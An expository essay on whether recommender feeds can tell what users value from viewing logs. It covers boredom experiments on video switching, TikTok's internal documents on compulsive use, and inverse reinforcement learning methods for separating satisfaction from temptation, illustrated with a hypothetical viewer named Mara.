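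Switching on a feed can lead to something better. The researchers had deliberately removed that benefit from this experiment by making the videos equally interesting, but they partly restored it in a fifth experiment, in which 174 students used YouTube. For ten minutes the students watched as they normally would, and for another ten they watched one video of their own choice without skipping. Boredom was still higher when they could switch, but only slightly (2.74 compared with 2.49), and satisfaction was practically the same. The difference in boredom disappeared in an analysis that included the students' boredom at other points in the session.

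The last two experiments, with older and more varied participants, found no overall effect. One used articles and the other used videos. In the video experiment, average boredom was 2.40 with switching and 2.38 without, but the order mattered:

| Order | Bored with one video | Bored when free to switch |
|---|---|---|
| One video first | 2.04 | 2.51 |
| Switching first | 2.69 | 2.30 |

People were more bored in whichever condition came second. This might be fatigue, or, as Tam and Inzlicht suggest, a spell of switching might raise people's expectations and make a single video feel dull afterwards. In support of the second explanation, people who switched first felt more strongly throughout that they were missing out on other videos. If that explanation is right, some of the boredom caused by an evening of switching between videos might come later, when the user tries to watch a film or read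 a book, and the platform would have no record of it.

The evidence therefore supports a modest effect among students watching videos several minutes long. None of these experiments used a short-video feed, where a clip may last eight seconds and there is less to interrupt.

### What a log would make of the switching

Suppose Mara is calm early in the evening and restless by eleven. She skips 30% of clips on any subject when calm and 80% when restless. She likes cooking and gardening equally, but the feed's algorithm predicts that she prefers cooking, so it shows her 90% of the cooking clips while she is calm and 90% of the gardening clips while she is restless. She will skip 35% of the cooking clips (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80%) and 75% of the gardening clips. These skip rates appear to confirm the prediction, but they differ only because she saw most of the cooking clips while calm and most of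 the gardening clips while restless.

An engineer can correct some of this by giving the model information about the session, such as how long it has lasted and how fast Mara has been swiping. The model can then compare cooking and gardening clips that she saw in a similar state. In Tam and Inzlicht's first experiment, people skipped more when the videos were boring, so a burst of skipping is a reasonable sign that a session is going badly.

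Even a better model of skipping wouldn't show that the switching itself was making her more bored. The platform would need to know how she would have felt if she had stayed with one video, but it doesn't measure how she feels, and its feed makes switching so easy that it rarely records what happens when users don't switch. It may even count the switching as a success if its ranking favours clips that lead users on to the next one.

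Asking users what they want would not necessarily help. Most students in the second experiment wanted to be able to switch and expected to enjoy watching more if they could, and their behaviour on YouTube would have suggested the same preference. So a platform could find that stated and revealed preferences agree and still be wrong about what makes its users feel better. To find out, it would need people to report how they felt after watching both ways, as Tam and Inzlicht's participants did.

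It would also help to know how people later feel about the videos they watched. *Binge-watching on TikTok vs Netflix*, a survey of 415 people by Wirz, Nguyen and Möri (2026), compared long sessions of short videos with long sessions of series and films. Short-video use was associated with more negative feelings about oneself, less recovery from daily stress and lower wellbeing. But people watch different things on the two services, perhaps at different times and in different moods, so the format may not be the cause.

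Khambatta and colleagues came closer to the right comparison by asking readers whether they had enjoyed a news article and whether it had left them better off. To run an equivalent test on a feed, researchers would record how long each person watched a clip, ask them at the time how much they enjoyed it, and ask the next day whether they were glad to have seen it. A clip could have high watch time and high enjoyment even though few people were glad to have seen it, like Mara's celebrity gossip.

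### TikTok's internal documents

TikTok has studied compulsive use of its app, and some of its findings became public through lawsuits in which American states accuse the company of harming young users. In October 2024, reporters published passages that had been redacted from Kentucky's lawsuit. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that TikTok's own research found that compulsive use correlates with a range of negative effects on mental health. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that an internal report by a group called TikTank described compulsive use as "rampant".

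The Nebraska Attorney General later published more extracts from the company's documents. One said that the "product in itself has baked into it compulsive use", and another compared its psychological effect to that of a slot machine. The documents listed infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications among the features that "limit user agency".

The most widely reported figure is 260 videos. Kentucky's investigators wrote that a user who has watched that many is likely to become addicted, and that this can take less than 35 minutes if each video lasts eight seconds. KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* explains that users reach what TikTok called the "habit moment" when they watch at least 260 videos in their first week with an account. It mentions the term in connection with the company's efforts to improve retention, which is whether users come back.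 A habit is not the same as an addiction, and a threshold for predicting who will return does not show that returning is bad for them. The threshold is also low, since Mara would pass it after 65 minutes of her first evening if each clip lasted fifteen seconds.

Lawyers for the states chose these extracts to support their case. TikTok's internal correlations, like published ones, do not show that the app caused distress, since people who were already distressed may use it compulsively. The documents are stronger evidence of what TikTok knew than of harm. People at the company distinguished compulsive use from use in general and considered compulsive use common, while the feed continued to learn from watch time.

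A TikTok spokesperson responded to the reporting by saying that the company has "robust safeguards", such as removing suspected underage users and setting default screen-time limits, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). Kentucky's lawsuit challenges some of these safeguards, including a tool that by default prompts young users after 60 minutes a day. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that TikTok tested the tool and found it had little impact.

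Inferring from revealed preference that teenagers who continued past the prompt wanted to keep watching may be wrong, because a prompt that is easy to dismiss would have as little effect on people who wanted to stop and couldn't as on people who were happy to continue. Adults in the phone-limit experiment cut their use when they could set their own limits, some of which they could not override immediately.

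## Inferring reward from viewing logs, and why logs fit many rewards

Some computer scientists try to work out from viewing logs whether people who keep watching really want to. They model how a user's rewards would produce behaviour, then use the model to infer the rewards from the behaviour in the log. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and produces behaviour.

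### Working backwards from an 80% watch rate

In an IRL model of a feed, the state is the situation the user faces, such as the clip on the screen and what she has recently watched. Her possible actions are to watch or swipe. The reward is a number for how good each action is for her in that state. The value of an action, Q, is its reward plus the value of whatever follows, with later rewards usually counting for less.

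The model also needs a rule that connects value to behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard one, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q):

P(watch) = exp(Q_watch) / (exp(Q_watch) + exp(Q_swipe))

A user who follows this rule usually takes the better action and sometimes takes the worse one.

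Suppose Mara watches 80% of the street fights her feed shows her. She is four times as likely to watch as to swipe, so the inferred advantage of watching is ln 4, or about 1.39. But suppose temptation adds 2 to the pull of watching. Her reflective value for watching is then 1.39 − 2, or about −0.61, and without the temptation she would watch only about 35% of the fights. The log is identical under either explanation, and another year of data would only make the 80% estimate more precise. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that no amount of such data can single out one answer.

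A log can fit several rewards even if the user is never tempted. Suppose Mara also watches 80% of clips about sowing seeds. They may bore her, but she may have noticed that watching them brings her more gardening clips, which she loves. If watching leads to a future worth 2 more to her than swiping does, and she counts the future at 90%, the immediate reward for watching is 1.39 − 1.8, or −0.41 relative to swiping. Shehab and colleagues give a formula for every reward that fits a given pattern of behaviour:

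r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + ν(s) − γν(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, s′ is the next state (averaged over the possible next states if the transition is random), and γ is the weight on the future. The function ν assigns a value to each state and can be almost any function. Each choice of ν gives a different reward that produces exactly the same behaviour.

The formula also doesn't determine the overall level of reward. Rewards of 1.39 for watching and 0 for swiping fit the log just as well as rewards of −2 and −3.39 do. A log of watching and swiping therefore can't show whether Mara likes anything on the feed. Adding "close the app" as an action would allow both to be compared with leaving, but temptation can distort that choice too.

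An analyst can sometimes resolve the gardening case by changing the environment, for example by showing Mara seed clips in a setting where watching them does not affect later recommendations. A rational user who was only training the feed would then start swiping past them. Temptation is harder to remove this way because Mara may still feel it in each new setting.

### How MTRec estimates "mental reward"

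*MTRec* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies IRL directly to recommendation. The aim is to recover "mental reward", its term for a user's private feeling of satisfaction after responding to an item. This is close to what "intrinsic reward" has meant so far. In the paper's example, a reader clicks on an attractive headline and then finds the article unpleasant, but the log records the click as a success.

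Earlier work on recommenders mostly treated the system as the agent and the user as part of its environment. MTRec reverses these roles:

1. Treat the user as an agent. The state is her history plus the item on display, and her action is a positive or negative response, such as a click or a skip.
2. Assume that she acts to maximise her total mental reward over time. Her log then counts as a record of expert behaviour.
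3. Train a neural network to estimate Q for each action. Training raises the probability that the exp(Q) rule gives to the actions she took, while a penalty discourages large rewards.
4. Have the network output ten numbers for each action instead of one, and use their average as Q. The ten numbers are quantiles, which describe a spread of possible values, because the same item might please her more on one day than another. The researchers call this quantile regression inverse Q-learning.
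5. Recover the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ ln Σ exp Q(s′, a′), where the sum runs over the actions available next.
6. Train the recommender with an extra loss, a second quantity that training tries to make small.

The extra loss in the last step is −[r(click) × F + r(skip) × (1 − F)], where F is the recommender's predicted chance of a click and r is the reward model's estimate of how much each action satisfies the user. The researchers multiply this loss by a weight and add it to the usual loss for wrong predictions. Suppose users click on a kind of item 80% of the time, and the weight is 0.2. If r is 1 higher for skipping than for clicking, the prediction that minimises the combined loss falls from 80% to about 76%. If r is 1 higher for clicking, the prediction rises to about 83%. The recommender therefore still mostly predicts behaviour,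 but it adjusts its predictions towards items that the reward model rates highly.

The penalty in the third step changes the inferred rewards. For Mara's 80% choice alone, with no later clips and the researchers' penalty strength, the published objective gives rewards of about 0.15 for watching and −0.60 for swiping. The gap is 0.75, compared with 1.39 without the penalty. A different penalty would give different rewards from the same log, so the inferred rewards depend partly on a setting that an engineer chose.

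### MTRec's results

The researchers first tested MTRec on Amazon reviews of books and electronics, where the task was to predict whether a customer would review a given product. They added MTRec to eight existing recommendation models. Their main measure of accuracy, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. AUC improved in all sixteen comparisons, but only by 0.0003 to 0.0146. A second score, which estimates how a model would perform online and is higher for models likely to follow long user histories, improved much more, rising from 0.60 to 0.87 for one widely used model on the electronics data.

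Much of the gain in accuracy came from IRL in general. A simpler version that estimated one value per action did better than the ten-number version in four of the sixteen AUC comparisons.

The next test used Virtual Taobao, a simulator of the Chinese shopping site. Adding mental reward raised the average click rate from 54% to 68% with one learning method and from 71% to 91% with another. But the researchers had trained the reward model on 100,000 simulated sessions selected for click rates above 50%. A reward inferred from sessions with many clicks should help a recommender get clicks, even if it doesn't measure satisfaction. The simulated shoppers also have no private feelings that the reward model could infer.

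The researchers ran MTRec for seven days on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. Average viewing time was about 7% higher than with a recommender trained to predict whether users click on videos. The researchers present this increase as a sign of better recommendations and better engagement.

This is a large commercial gain, but as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer viewing doesn't necessarily mean users are more satisfied. The control recommender also learned only from clicks. MTRec may have raised viewing time by extracting more information about future behaviour from the same log, which would help the platform without measuring satisfaction.

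### Could the log reveal a regretted click?

Zhao, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct record of mental reward to check their estimates against, so they looked for patterns that seemed plausible. On the book data, average inferred reward fell over the first ten steps of a customer's history, which they attribute to users getting tired. But each step in that data is a book review, and a customer's reviews may be weeks apart, so fatigue is a doubtful explanation. They also found that the model gave a low reward to many actions that users had taken. They read this as evidence of the mismatch they were looking for, but a badly fitted model could produce the same pattern.

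Amazon reviews come with star ratings, which indicate satisfaction imperfectly but much better than the existence of a review does. The researchers could have tested whether inferred rewards were higher for five-star than for one-star purchases, but they report no such comparison. They say they plan to evaluate the reward model with large-scale human studies.

They defend the method by arguing that dissatisfaction shows in later behaviour. A reader who feels uncomfortable after an article loses interest in the topic and probably won't click on similar news again. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that a log contains only first reactions. If people learn to avoid misleading headlines, the log will contain fewer clicks on them, and the network will lower its estimate of their value.

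The formula for recovering reward fits this defence less well. It subtracts the value of what comes next, so if a bad article makes the rest of the session worth less, the formula subtracts less and, for a given Q, gives a higher reward for the original click. That would be right for a reader who foresaw this and clicked anyway, since she must have really wanted to read the article. But a reader misled by the headline had a false belief, and MTRec has no variable for false beliefs.

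Temptation is a bigger problem, because a tempted user may keep coming back. Mara feels queasy after the fight but watches the next one too. Her later viewing matches her earlier viewing, so MTRec would infer that fights satisfy her. The assumption that users maximise satisfaction rules out temptation, the case in which a platform most needs to distinguish satisfaction from behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

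Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't avoid that assumption by having a program consider many combinations of rewards and biases and pick the simplest one that fits, even though scientists often choose between theories this way.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can always produce the observed behaviour, whatever the reward is.

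Three of the resulting explanations are especially simple. Applied to Mara, they would be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner makes her do what she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always picks the worst option.

The second is revealed preference in its purest form. It fits Mara's log perfectly, as do the other two.

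Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of Mara's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Each of the three explanations above adds only a few lines to that description, so all three are among the simplest available.

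A sensible explanation also has to specify which of Mara's choices are mistakes, and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for something. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers had this effect, and it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would need to include the size of the effect for each product. This detail makes the explanation longer, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

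Favouring simpler explanations also does not distinguish a reward from its opposite. "Choose the best option" and "choose the worst option" are about equally long as programs, so if a sensible reward explains Mara's behaviour, the negative of that reward, combined with a planner that chooses the lowest-reward option, explains it almost as briefly.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex. Their evidence includes the fact that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person.

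Nobody would believe that Mara always picks what she likes least, but nothing in the log counts against it, so the reason to reject it must come from elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann call such outside premises normative assumptions, and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Every IRL method, including MTRec, must make a normative assumption, so it is useful to ask whether that assumption is true of people on feeds.

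### Assuming a known bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) predates that result and takes its assumptions from psychology. Its motivating example is someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. Evans and colleagues therefore allow for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which rewards lose value quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. They divide a reward that arrives after a delay d by 1 + kd, where k measures the strength of the bias.

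Their test cases are walks around a small map with places to eat. As an invented example with k = 1, suppose a doughnut is worth 6 when eaten and −4 one step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 2 and then 4. Without discounting, the café is better, with a total of 6 against 2 for the doughnut. From a starting point three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café, the discounted value of the café is 2/6 + 4/7, or about 0.9, and that of the doughnut is 6/4 − 4/5, or 0.7, so the walker sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the café two steps away, the discounted value of the doughnut is 6 − 4/2 = 4 and that of the café is 2/3 + 4/4, or about 1.7, so the walker buys a doughnut.

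Evans and colleagues call such a walker naive, because she doesn't predict that she will change her mind. A sophisticated walker predicts this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Both routes are evidence that the walker prefers the café, and the final purchase alone would not provide that evidence.

In one example, someone eats at a doughnut shop on two days out of three and on the other day takes the long way round to the café. A model that treats every deviation as random noise infers a preference for doughnuts. The model that includes temptation gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three days to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that most people would make the same inference as the model.

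The comparison with human judges is also limited because the judges were guessing what an imaginary walker wanted. Evans and colleagues recognise this limitation and call for better standards. A second group, given no background information about the walker, explained the same routes more often by false beliefs or ordinary preferences than by temptation. People, too, have trouble telling these explanations apart after seeing only a few choices.

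On a feed, a detour would be something Mara does to keep herself away from a clip, such as setting a limit before she starts. A log of watches and swipes contains few such actions. An analyst can still apply the method to the log, but the conclusion will depend heavily on how much temptation the analyst assumed.

Assuming the wrong bias can also make the inference worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a model that attributes everything to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

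A bias can even make preferences easier to infer if the analyst knows what the bias is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would walk away from a hole whichever of two rewards was larger, so the analyst can't infer their preference from the walk. An optimist would take the risk and head for the larger reward, revealing which one it is.

### Learning the bias from data

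Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. They simulated agents moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares held rewards or penalties. Some agents were rational, while others gave in to temptation, planned only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how each kind of agent planned, and then to infer which rewards the agent was pursuing.

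Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the program needed some extra information. Shah and colleagues first gave one version 7,000 examples that included the agent's rewards. They gave another version no rewards, but started it from the assumption that the agent was close to rational and let it adjust from there. They scored each method by planning a route with its inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that route collected. They also tested how well the method predicted the agent's moves on new grids.

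The table shows the results for the naive agent, which gives in to temptations it failed to foresee.

| Method | Share of maximum reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is perfectly rational | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Assume it is rational with random noise | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Learn the bias from examples with known rewards | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Learn bias and rewards together, starting near rationality | 87.5% | 61.8% |
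| Learn both together, with no such start | 2.6% | 71.1% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best but recovered almost none of the agent's reward. Prediction scores are an imperfect measure here, because a square often has several equally good moves. Even so, the result is a clear example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann warned about, and it shows why MTRec's better predictions on Amazon data are poor evidence that it found the right rewards.

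Averaged over all twelve kinds of agent, learning the bias from known rewards collected 89.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 79.7% for assuming noisy rationality and 67.0% for assuming perfect rationality. But the neural network planned imprecisely. For a rational agent, a method with an exact planner and the right assumption collected 98.1%, while the network that learned from known rewards collected 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, and recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about people.

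The experiment took place in simulation, where the researchers knew the true rewards because they had set them. They also assumed that an agent has the same bias in every task. This may not be true of people on feeds, since Mara could choose sensibly among recipe clips and still be unable to stop watching street fights. Still, the gain from known rewards suggests that a platform should look for a set of clips whose value to the user it knows from something other than the log, such as a survey.

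### Inattention instead of temptation

Some bad choices come from limited attention rather than temptation. Mara may watch a dull clip because working out whether it is dull would take more effort than letting it play. Economists call this rational inattention. The user decides how much attention to give to learning about an option, then makes the best choice she can from what she has noticed.

*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) fits such a model to about 140,000 videos from 2007 to 2015. It first tests whether any utility function could explain the behaviour, which MTRec does not do. To pass, the data must show that people could not do better by switching from one action to another, given what they appear to know, and that they could not do better overall by swapping the attention they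 pay to one kind of video with the attention they pay to another.

The agents in this study are groups of users, not individuals. Hoiles and colleagues classified each video by whether it had more than 10,000 views after one day. They measured the group's response after two days by the number of comments and the balance of likes and dislikes. The data passed both checks for 10 of YouTube's 18 categories, which contained 90% of the videos. The other categories came close to passing. The fitted utilities predicted commenting behaviour with 83% accuracy.

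The result depends on letting the cost of attention take almost any form. When Hoiles and colleagues used the standard formula for that cost, which measures how much information a person takes in, only two of the ten categories passed exactly, although the others were close. A flexible cost can account for behaviour that would otherwise count against the model, much as a flexible planner can in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

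Hoiles and colleagues also conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos, but the two checks alone can't establish this. They compare different responses to videos of the same popularity, so adding a fixed amount to the utility of every response to a popular video leaves both checks unchanged. This is the same freedom as ν in Shehab and colleagues' formula. Popular videos may matter more to commenters, or they may have more viewers who might comment.

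Rational inattention and temptation would have different consequences for a platform. If Mara watches fights because she can't tell in time that they are bad, a clear label would help her. If she watches because she is tempted, she already knows what she is getting, and the label might attract her. Passing the YouTube test shows that inattention could explain a group's behaviour, but it doesn't rule out temptation as an explanation for the same log.

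### Reporting every reward that fits

Hoiles and colleagues' method returns a set of utility functions that fit the data. Krishnamurthy, one of the co-authors, argues in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) that a single best estimate of a utility function is not useful. The kind of choices he studies reveal only an order of preference, so any change to the utility values that keeps the order fits equally well. An analyst can still use the whole set to predict what someone will do next and to say how certain the prediction is.

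For Mara's fights, the set of possible values depends on how strong temptation could be. If temptation adds between 0 and 1 to the pull of watching, her reflective value is between 0.39 and 1.39, so the platform can conclude that she wants the fights. If it could add as much as 2, the range is −0.61 to 1.39, and the platform can't tell whether to show them. Reporting only the estimate of 1.39 would leave out this uncertainty.

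*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to narrow such a set by combining evidence from several imperfect sources. The analyst sets a limit on how far each source's behaviour might fall short of the best possible, and the method keeps only the rewards under which every source stays within its limit. Adding a source never enlarges the set, and the paper shows exactly when it makes the set smaller. Under some conditions, the set shrinks towards the right rewards even if none of the sources behaves nearly optimally.

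Mara in the morning and Mara at night could serve as two sources. Suppose she chooses between science and gossip, and the two rewards add up to 1. In the morning she picks science 90% of the time, and the analyst assumes that her average reward is within 0.1 of the best she could get. Science must then be worth at least 0.44. At night she picks science 20% of the time, and the analyst allows a shortfall of up to 0.5, so science can be worth at most about 0.81. Together, these limits put the reward for science between 0.44 and 0.81, and in most of that range science is worth more than gossip.

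If the analyst instead trusts Mara as much at night as in the morning and allows a shortfall of only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 0.44 and 0.56. The platform would conclude that she is close to indifferent. The answer looks more precise only because the analyst made a stronger assumption about how well she chooses at night. If a declared limit is too strict, the method can exclude her true reward.

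Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also compare their approach with maximum entropy IRL, the family of methods MTRec builds on. These methods tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often. The researchers construct cases in which such a method stays wrong by a fixed amount, while their own method's error can be made arbitrarily small. However, their experiments used grids and language models, and all their sources share one true reward. Users of a feed have different tastes, so a platform would have to decide which users want the same things before pooling their data. The method also allows some useless answers, such as an equal reward for every action, unless the analyst adds conditions to exclude them.

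## Using return visits and models of temptation to separate reward from impulse

An analyst need not give all of Mara's actions equal weight. Letting the next clip play takes no thought, whereas opening the app the next day, rating a video or pressing a dislike button usually takes some. Several research groups have built models on this difference. Each adds an assumption about which behaviour is more deliberate, because a log of watching and swiping doesn't contain that information.

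### Two reasons to come back

In *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Meta infer what users value from when they return. They reason that a satisfying session keeps bringing a user back for a long time, while the effect of a merely tempting one soon wears off. In their model, the rate of visits rises and falls with what the user has seen, whereas in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a user either keeps visiting or quits.

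The model is a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The events are visits to the app:

visit rate = μ + the sum over past visits of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past sessions, and s is the time since each past visit. α₁ is the average number of further visits that a session directly triggers through impulse, and β₁ is how fast this effect fades. α₂ and β₂ are the same quantities for satisfaction, which Agarwal and colleagues call utility. They assume that β₂ is smaller than β₁, so each visit raises the visit rate briefly through impulse and for longer through satisfaction.

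The size of each boost depends on the content. The platform describes each clip by a list of features and averages these over the session. Each user has two sets of tastes, one for impulse and one for utility, and the better a session matches a set, the larger that set's α. The platform looks for the tastes and fading speeds that make the recorded visit times most likely, then ranks clips by the utility tastes alone.

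Suppose an evening of science clips gives Mara α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4, and an evening of street fights gives her the reverse. With β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 per day, the fights raise her visit rate by 1.7 visits per day immediately afterwards, and the science raises it by 0.8. A day later, the fights add 0.07 and the science adds 0.15. Each evening directly triggers half a visit on average, so only the timing of the visits distinguishes the two evenings.

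### When visit times are enough

Agarwal and colleagues prove that visit times can single out one set of tastes and fading speeds, which a log of watching cannot do. The proof uses the fact that a sum of two exponential curves with different speeds can be split in only one way. It needs several conditions:

- Impulse and satisfaction fade at different speeds. If the speeds are equal, the formula depends only on α₁ + α₂, and the science and the fights look identical.
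- The platform knows the features of everything the user saw, and her sessions vary enough to cover all of them. Someone who only ever sees fights reveals nothing about her taste for science.
- What the platform shows at a given time does not depend on when she visited before.
- During at least one stretch of time, she would see the same items whenever she arrived.

The third condition is hard to meet on a real feed because the feed updates its recommendations after every session. A platform could come closer by choosing some users' clips at random for a while, though those users would probably enjoy the feed less.

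The proof also assumes unlimited data. *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026), which fits a simpler Hawkes process to episodes of pain in sickle cell disease, shows that different parameter values can fit almost equally well when there are few events, the observation period is short, or an effect dies out before the next event. At β₁ = 4, the impulse effect halves about every four hours, so data from a person who opens the app once a day would contain little evidence of it.

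Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on visits simulated from the model itself. The estimates improved with more data and with a wider gap between the two fading speeds. When the speeds were equal, the estimated tastes were badly wrong. Ranking by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation, while ranking by impulse and utility combined achieved about half that, even when the two conflicted only slightly. The ranking method mattered much less when most of the catalogue suited the user's utility tastes.

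These tests show that the method works on people who behave as the model assumes. They also used a lot of data. The test of fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user, and Mara would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions at ten visits a day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but two people who visit at similar times might have different reasons.

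### Comparing choices with ratings

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, instead compare what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. Both differ from person to person. Choices and ratings both depend on a weighted average of the two values, but ratings give more weight to enrichment because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

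Suppose enrichment counts for a quarter of Mara's choices and three-quarters of her ratings. Her behaviour implies that celebrity gossip scores 5 as a choice and 3 as a rating. Then

¼ × enrichment + ¾ × temptation = 5

¾ × enrichment + ¼ × temptation = 3

The solution is an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 6, but it depends on the weights, which the platform does not know either. If ratings reflected only enrichment and choices only temptation, the same scores would give 3 and 5. To narrow the possibilities, the method assumes that a few shared features explain the enrichment and temptation of every item for every user. It then fits all the unknowns together, penalising wrong predictions of ratings and cases where an option the user passed over scores higher than the one she chose.

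The model also includes whatever else the user could be doing. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it four months later, unwatched. They finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight. Recommending the most enriching item achieves little if the user picks something else, so the platform should maximise the enrichment of what she ends up doing:

expected enrichment = P(she takes the item) × its enrichment + P(she does not) × average enrichment of the alternative

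Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with full knowledge of users' tastes and how often each alternative is available does best by maximising this quantity one round at a time. The table applies the rule to three clips, assuming that the pull of Mara's alternatives follows a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Clip | Enrichment | Temptation | Chance she watches | Result if the alternative is worth 1 | Result if the alternative is worth 5 |
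|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 2 | 6 | 84% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Documentary | 6 | 2 | 16% | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Funny science clip | 4 | 5 | 77% | 3.3 | 4.2 |

A platform that learned from her choices would show the gossip, and one that learned from her ratings would show the documentary. If she would otherwise use another app that is worth little to her, the funny science clip is best because she will probably watch it. If she would otherwise sleep, the documentary is best, mainly because she will probably ignore it and go to bed.

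In this model, an extra recommendation can harm the user. If the platform put the gossip beside the documentary, Mara would choose the gossip. For the same reason, it is risky to learn about users by offering them variety, as Besbes and colleagues' PEAR policy does, since a wider selection is more likely to include something tempting.

The evidence again comes from simulation, with 1,000 users and 250 items. The method gave users more enrichment than ranking by choices, ratings, enrichment or temptation, even when it had to estimate their tastes. When the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by choices did better than ranking by ratings because it kept users from leaving for the less enriching alternatives.

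Anwar and colleagues also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. It does not record which films people were offered, so they simulated the offers and counted films outside their sample as the alternatives. They assumed that ratings measured pure enrichment, estimated temptation from the simulated choices, and then tested their recommender on simulated users who behaved according to those estimates. Their recommender again did best, but this is weak evidence about real viewers, because the test depended on their model of temptation being correct.

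A platform would also need to survey people about how worthwhile their other activities are. Anwar and colleagues say that the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than social feeds, where showing an item almost guarantees that the user consumes it. On an autoplaying feed, temptation would mainly affect whether Mara stays, which this model does not focus on.

### What one person's signals mean

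Ratings are scarce on most feeds, and people use the other buttons in different ways. One user comments to thank the creator, and another only when angry. Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, try to learn what each user's signals mean instead of giving a comment the same weight for everybody. In interaction-grounded learning, the program must infer the reward from feedback, without observing it directly.

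They assume that a user is satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied, and that she expresses each reaction in the same way whatever the item. A signal can then carry information about the item only through her reaction to it. The method works as follows:

1. Train a model to guess which item the user saw from who she is and how she responded.
2. Compare the guess with the chance that she would have seen that item anyway. If her response more than doubles the chance, infer that she was not indifferent.
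3. Treat the reaction as negative if she used a signal that only dissatisfied people use, such as a dislike, and otherwise as positive. An engineer has to set how often dissatisfied people give such a signal.
4. Train the recommender on the inferred reactions.

Suppose the feed shows Mara one of ten clips at random, and one of the ten is about baking. Knowing that she commented raises the chance that she saw the baking clip from 10% to 35%, so she probably had a real reaction to it. If knowing that she stayed silent leaves the chance near 10%, silence probably means indifference. The method infers a real reaction when a response more than doubles the chance of an item, because it assumes that users are indifferent to more than half of what they would see at random. Under that assumption, a response that means indifference can never more than double the chance of any item.

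Maghakian and colleagues tested this on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The three-state method roughly matched a reward formula that engineers built by hand. A version with only two states, which could not distinguish dissatisfaction from satisfaction, produced about 34% more dislikes than the hand-built formula. In a separate simulation of Facebook news, a recommender that maximised comments left three of five groups of readers more dissatisfied, while the three-state method served all five groups about equally well.

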